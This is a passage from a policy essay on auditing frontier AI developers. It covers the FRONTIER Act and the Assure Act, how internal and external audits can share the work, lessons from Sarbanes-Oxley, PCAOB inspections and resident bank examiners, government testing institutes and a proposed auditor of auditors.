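The second check applies to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each would have to retain a federally licensed IVO to assess continuously whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day. This check goes well beyond a yearly report because an auditor's finding could stop a model within days.

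The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, contains an unusual incentive for auditors to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out. An auditor that stayed quiet to keep a client could therefore lose its whole business. It could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, so it would have a strong reason to keep them up to date.

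The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire, though Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were staying independent of the industry. The incentive also works only if somebody discovers the failure, and a near-catastrophe may leave no public trace.

The standard itself is harder to defend. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass if the chance of disaster were one in a million, for an expected loss of $1 million, but fail if the chance were one in a hundred, for an expected loss of $10 billion. No auditor today could reliably tell these two cases apart, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions, and developers would have a reason to prefer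 the more optimistic IVO.

#### Support and prospects

The sponsors want a single national standard, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says would prevent a patchwork of state rules. On catastrophic risk, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI, so New York City could probably keep its hiring audits.

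In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company supports "parts of" the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for outside assessments. OpenAI had earlier favoured voluntary commitments, so its support shows that a developer can see advantages in compulsory audits, such as competitors having to pay for them too. OpenAI may also value one set of rules instead of several state ones.

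The bill has not progressed far since it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

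This Congress has until early January 2027 to pass the bill, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that advances in technology have made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. That criticism is fair for detailed technical rules but less so for this bill, which would require auditors to keep their methods current.

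#### California's Assure Act

A proposed California law, the Assure Act, would station outside auditors in AI companies. They could examine a new version or an incident immediately, whereas METR had to wait for an invitation to OpenAI and then for two more. The stationed auditors would also get to know the company's systems almost as well as its own staff do.

Resident auditors might get to know the staff too well, since they would see the same people every day. Supplier inspectors tended to be more lenient at sites they already knew. Regular rotation would reduce that risk but lose some of the auditors' knowledge. The Assure Act is not yet law, and the FRONTIER Act in its current form would probably prevent California from imposing it on frontier developers.

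## Ways of combining internal and external audits

Internal auditors can check a system every day, but outsiders have little reason to trust their results. Brundage and colleagues don't consider an internal audit team independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. One solution is for the internal team to run the checks and keep the records, while an external auditor tests whether both are reliable. Frontier developers mostly lack this combination. Gomez and colleagues report that developers pay for outside tests of particular abilities and obtain security certificates, but see little evidence that outsiders check a company's controls as a whole or whether it follows its own safety framework.

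### How the two can divide the work

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor's internal auditors run 1,000 checks a year and record each result. The external auditor picks some at random and repeats them. If a share *e* of the recorded results is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one wrong result is about

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a sample of 60, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding an error if 5 per cent of the results are wrong, but only a 45 per cent chance if 1 per cent are. Checking a small sample is therefore likely to expose a careless team but will often miss a rare mistake.

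Repeating old checks won't show the auditor which checks nobody ran, so it also needs tests of its own. With the board's permission, it could secretly feed the vendor's monitoring software a version of the tool with a known age bias and see whether anyone reports the problem. It shouldn't copy the internal team's methods to save money, because a test that misses age bias will miss it again when someone else runs it. If an outside firm supplies specialists to the internal team, the vendor should hire a different firm as its external auditor so that no firm checks its own work.

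Illinois will require part of this arrangement from 2028, when auditors must assess large developers' internal controls.

### One finding, from alert to repair

Imagine that the vendor updates its tool on a Monday. That evening its monitoring software reports that applicants over 50 now pass at 68 per cent of the rate of younger ones, down from 91 per cent. In a well-designed system, the finding would go through six steps:

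| Step | What should happen | How the vendor could suppress it | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software records the drop | Engineers raise the alarm threshold or delete the entry | A planted fault that sets off no alarm; records that reveal later changes |
| Internal audit | The team confirms the drop and rates it serious | A manager has it rated minor | An outside auditor who re-examines a random sample of closed alerts |
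| Board | The chief audit executive reports it | Someone leaves it off the agenda | A comparison of the serious findings with the board's minutes |
| External audit | The auditor tests the finding and the vendor's response | The auditor softens its report to keep the client | A second auditor who repeats the work |
| Regulator | It receives the full report | The vendor sends an edited one | A copy that comes directly from the auditor |
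| Repair | The vendor corrects the tool and someone tests it again | The vendor corrects only the cases in the original test | A new test on recent applicants |

The vendor could withdraw the update on Monday night without waiting for an outsider, so this arrangement keeps the speed of an internal audit. The external auditor might arrive months later and check whether the vendor acted on the alert. If the vendor didn't, the tool could have rejected many older applicants by then. A duty to report serious alerts to the regulator immediately would shorten that delay.

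The first step is the most vulnerable because the later checks mostly rely on the record of the alert. If an engineer stops the software from recording an alert, the board's minutes will still match the list of closed alerts. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, and even rewards, partly to uncover information that a company has withheld. Staff may also write less down if they know that outsiders will read the records, so an auditor should treat an unexplained gap as a finding.

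If the company publishes only a summary of the audit report, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to state whether the summary is fair. The company's objections would also go on the record, so readers could see what it disputed and how the auditor answered.

### The American system for financial audits

After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a similar division of work for the accounts of listed companies. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains how it works. Section 404(a) makes managers assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. One such control might require a second person to approve large payments. Under Section 404(b), the company's outside auditor tests those controls and gives its own opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress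 created, sets standards for the auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, approves the PCAOB's rules and budget.

All listed companies must do the management assessment, but the smallest ones and many newly listed ones don't need the outside test.

#### What it costs and whether it helps

GAO studied 98 companies that lost this exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year the outside test became compulsory. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run of the test. The sample doesn't represent all companies, and some pay far more. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fees rose from about $900,000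 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, but the PCAOB replied that its standard had not changed since 2007.

The evidence that outside testing prevents errors is mixed. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5 per cent of small companies exempt from the testing made important corrections to their published accounts each year, compared with 2.7 per cent of medium-sized companies that had to have it. The rate was 4 per cent among "emerging growth" companies, which are also exempt, but these tend to be younger and might make more mistakes anyway.

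External auditors also miss many weak controls. GAO cites a study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned only 34 per cent of them about their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The rest had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. An AI developer's external auditor could also approve a monitoring system that doesn't work.

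The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, proposed in May 2026, would require the outside test only for companies that have been listed for at least five years and have at least $2 billion of shares held by investors. About 60 per cent of the companies that now need the test would be exempt, according to *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ). CAQ represents audit firms, which would lose the work, but it attributes the estimate to the SEC. The SEC accepts that accounts may become less reliable but argues that lower costs will encourage more companies to list.

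#### What inspectors find when they audit the auditors

PCAOB inspectors examine part of an auditor's work and record a serious deficiency if the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The table combines figures from *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (Thomson Reuters, 2025), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

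| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all inspected firms | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | no figure |
| 2021 | 34% | no figure |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The PCAOB originally gave a deficiency rate of 39 per cent for all firms in 2024. Ho and Flook note that inspectors choose audits largely because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how often auditors fall short. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a correction.

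Even so, two decades after the law passed, inspectors found that nearly half the audits they examined in 2023 lacked enough evidence. Nobody would have known this without the inspections, which is a strong argument for checking AI auditors too. But the finding also suggests that such checks may not solve the problem quickly.

The sudden improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the improvement. It calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 6,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a Big Four rate of 14 to 17 per cent rather than the actual 8.

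The blog's alternative explanation, described there as speculative, is political. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, first before the PCAOB's board and then before the SEC, and the public never sees the findings they get removed. Many smaller American firms' inspection results also improved sharply in 2025, which could reflect better audits or gentler inspections.

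Other changes do suggest that the PCAOB has become less demanding. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in 2026 the board proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. Elsewhere, audit regulators reported slightly more problems in 2025 than the year before, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

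An AI overseer could help settle this kind of doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after an auditor objected, and why it dropped them.

#### What doesn't carry over to AI

The outside auditor's opinion on controls describes them as they stood at the end of the financial year, which is acceptable for accounts because they cover a fixed period. At an AI developer, a yearly opinion would suit controls that change slowly, such as rules on who can stop a release, better than it would suit the filters on a particular model.

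An AI auditor's mistakes are also less likely to come to light than a financial auditor's. When a company corrects its accounts, researchers can check whether the auditor had given a warning, but weak safeguards against a cyberattack may go unnoticed until somebody attacks.

Exempting smaller companies makes less sense in AI too. The SEC defends its proposal by pointing out that the exempt companies would account for only 6.5 per cent of the value of shares held by investors. That is a reasonable measure of how much investors could lose, but a laboratory with few customers could still build a dangerous model.

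Funding may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Accounting Today reports that the PCAOB had revenue of $376.1 million in a year when it reviewed more than 880 audits. An overseer for a few frontier developers would review far fewer audits, though each would need experts who are harder to find.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

American bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. These examiners can read risk reports as they come out and question staff the same day, so they can react almost as fast as internal auditors. The bank can't choose or dismiss them, and the agency they work for can order the bank to make changes. At a frontier developer, a resident team could also monitor models that the company uses only internally. California's proposed Assure Act would station outside auditors in AI companies in much the same way.

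The main danger is that examiners come to share the bank's point of view. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, and one interviewee had seen this begin within three weeks on the job.

Resident examiners can also know about a problem and fail to pursue it. Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets may have opened two million or more accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners at the bank, and its 2017 review of its own performance found that these examiners knew in early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. The review found no evidence that the examiners had made the bank investigate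 the cause. Regulators did not fine Wells Fargo over the accounts until 2016.

In this case the internal alerts reached the regulator, so better access would not have helped. It might have helped to require examiners either to close a serious alert with written reasons or to refer it to enforcement staff who don't share an office with the bank's managers. Regulators can also rotate examiners, but AI has so few specialists that a developer might soon see the same people again.

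### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Neither depends on fees from developers, and government testers may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a private auditor can't.

They can also get results quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of a user's session, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had strong reasons to do so, since the flaws endangered its customers and were evidently easy to fix. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a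 developer would do if the only fix were to delay a profitable model.

Government testers don't rely on developers for contracts, but if they need a developer's permission for early access, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Neither institute began with the power to block a release. A government could give its testers a legal right of access and let a separate regulator act on what they find. But a developer's lawyers would then want to read every answer first, so the testers would lose some of the informal cooperation that now helps them work quickly.

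Most of this work is evaluation rather than full auditing. A test can show that a model helps with hacking, but not whether the developer's board was told. Government priorities can also change. In 2025 the US institute dropped "safety" from its name and focused more on national security and competitiveness. Neither institute would be much help to someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

Government testing could still provide the independent check in a system that otherwise relies on companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify what they say. The report adds that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, the state will have to rely more on trusting companies' claims than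 on checking them.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body for AI modelled on the PCAOB. It would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and inspect their work. After serious violations, it could fine an auditor, withdraw its accreditation or refer the case to the authorities. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with developers for experts.

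The body would affect speed indirectly, by keeping the goals of an audit stable and updating the methods as AI changes. Developers would still decide how soon an auditor got access, unless the law gave auditors a right to it.

Inspecting audits would have its greatest effect on company influence. One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. An auditor that expects this has a reason to be strict even if the developer chose and paid it. Repeated audits would also show how often two competent teams reach the same conclusion, which nobody yet knows for frontier AI.

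Because there would be few frontier audits, the body could inspect all of them instead of a sample. But with only ten a year, it could hardly tell whether quality was improving. If auditors did deficient work 30 per cent of the time on average, inspectors would still find no more than one deficient audit out of ten in about one year in seven, and the auditors could then claim a great improvement when nothing had changed.

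Withdrawing an audit firm's accreditation is a powerful threat only if the overseer can do without that firm. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, four large accountancy firms remained to take over its clients. If only three firms could audit a frontier model, an overseer might hesitate to close one, and the firms would know it. Fines, or a ban on the individuals responsible, would be easier to use.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that a government or an industry could capture the body. They suggest several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and audit industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing and removing its members. The PCAOB's recent history supports this advice, since one government agency was able to replace most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. However, the proposal also gives government the final say over the body's standards,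 so an administration that wanted weaker audits could refuse to approve stricter ones.

The body could punish auditors, but a separate law would have to make developers hire an auditor and fix the problems the auditor found. Such a law may take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues would like companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of AI audits, published at least quarterly. These reports could embarrass careless auditors, provided that the funders allow criticism of the auditors they use themselves.
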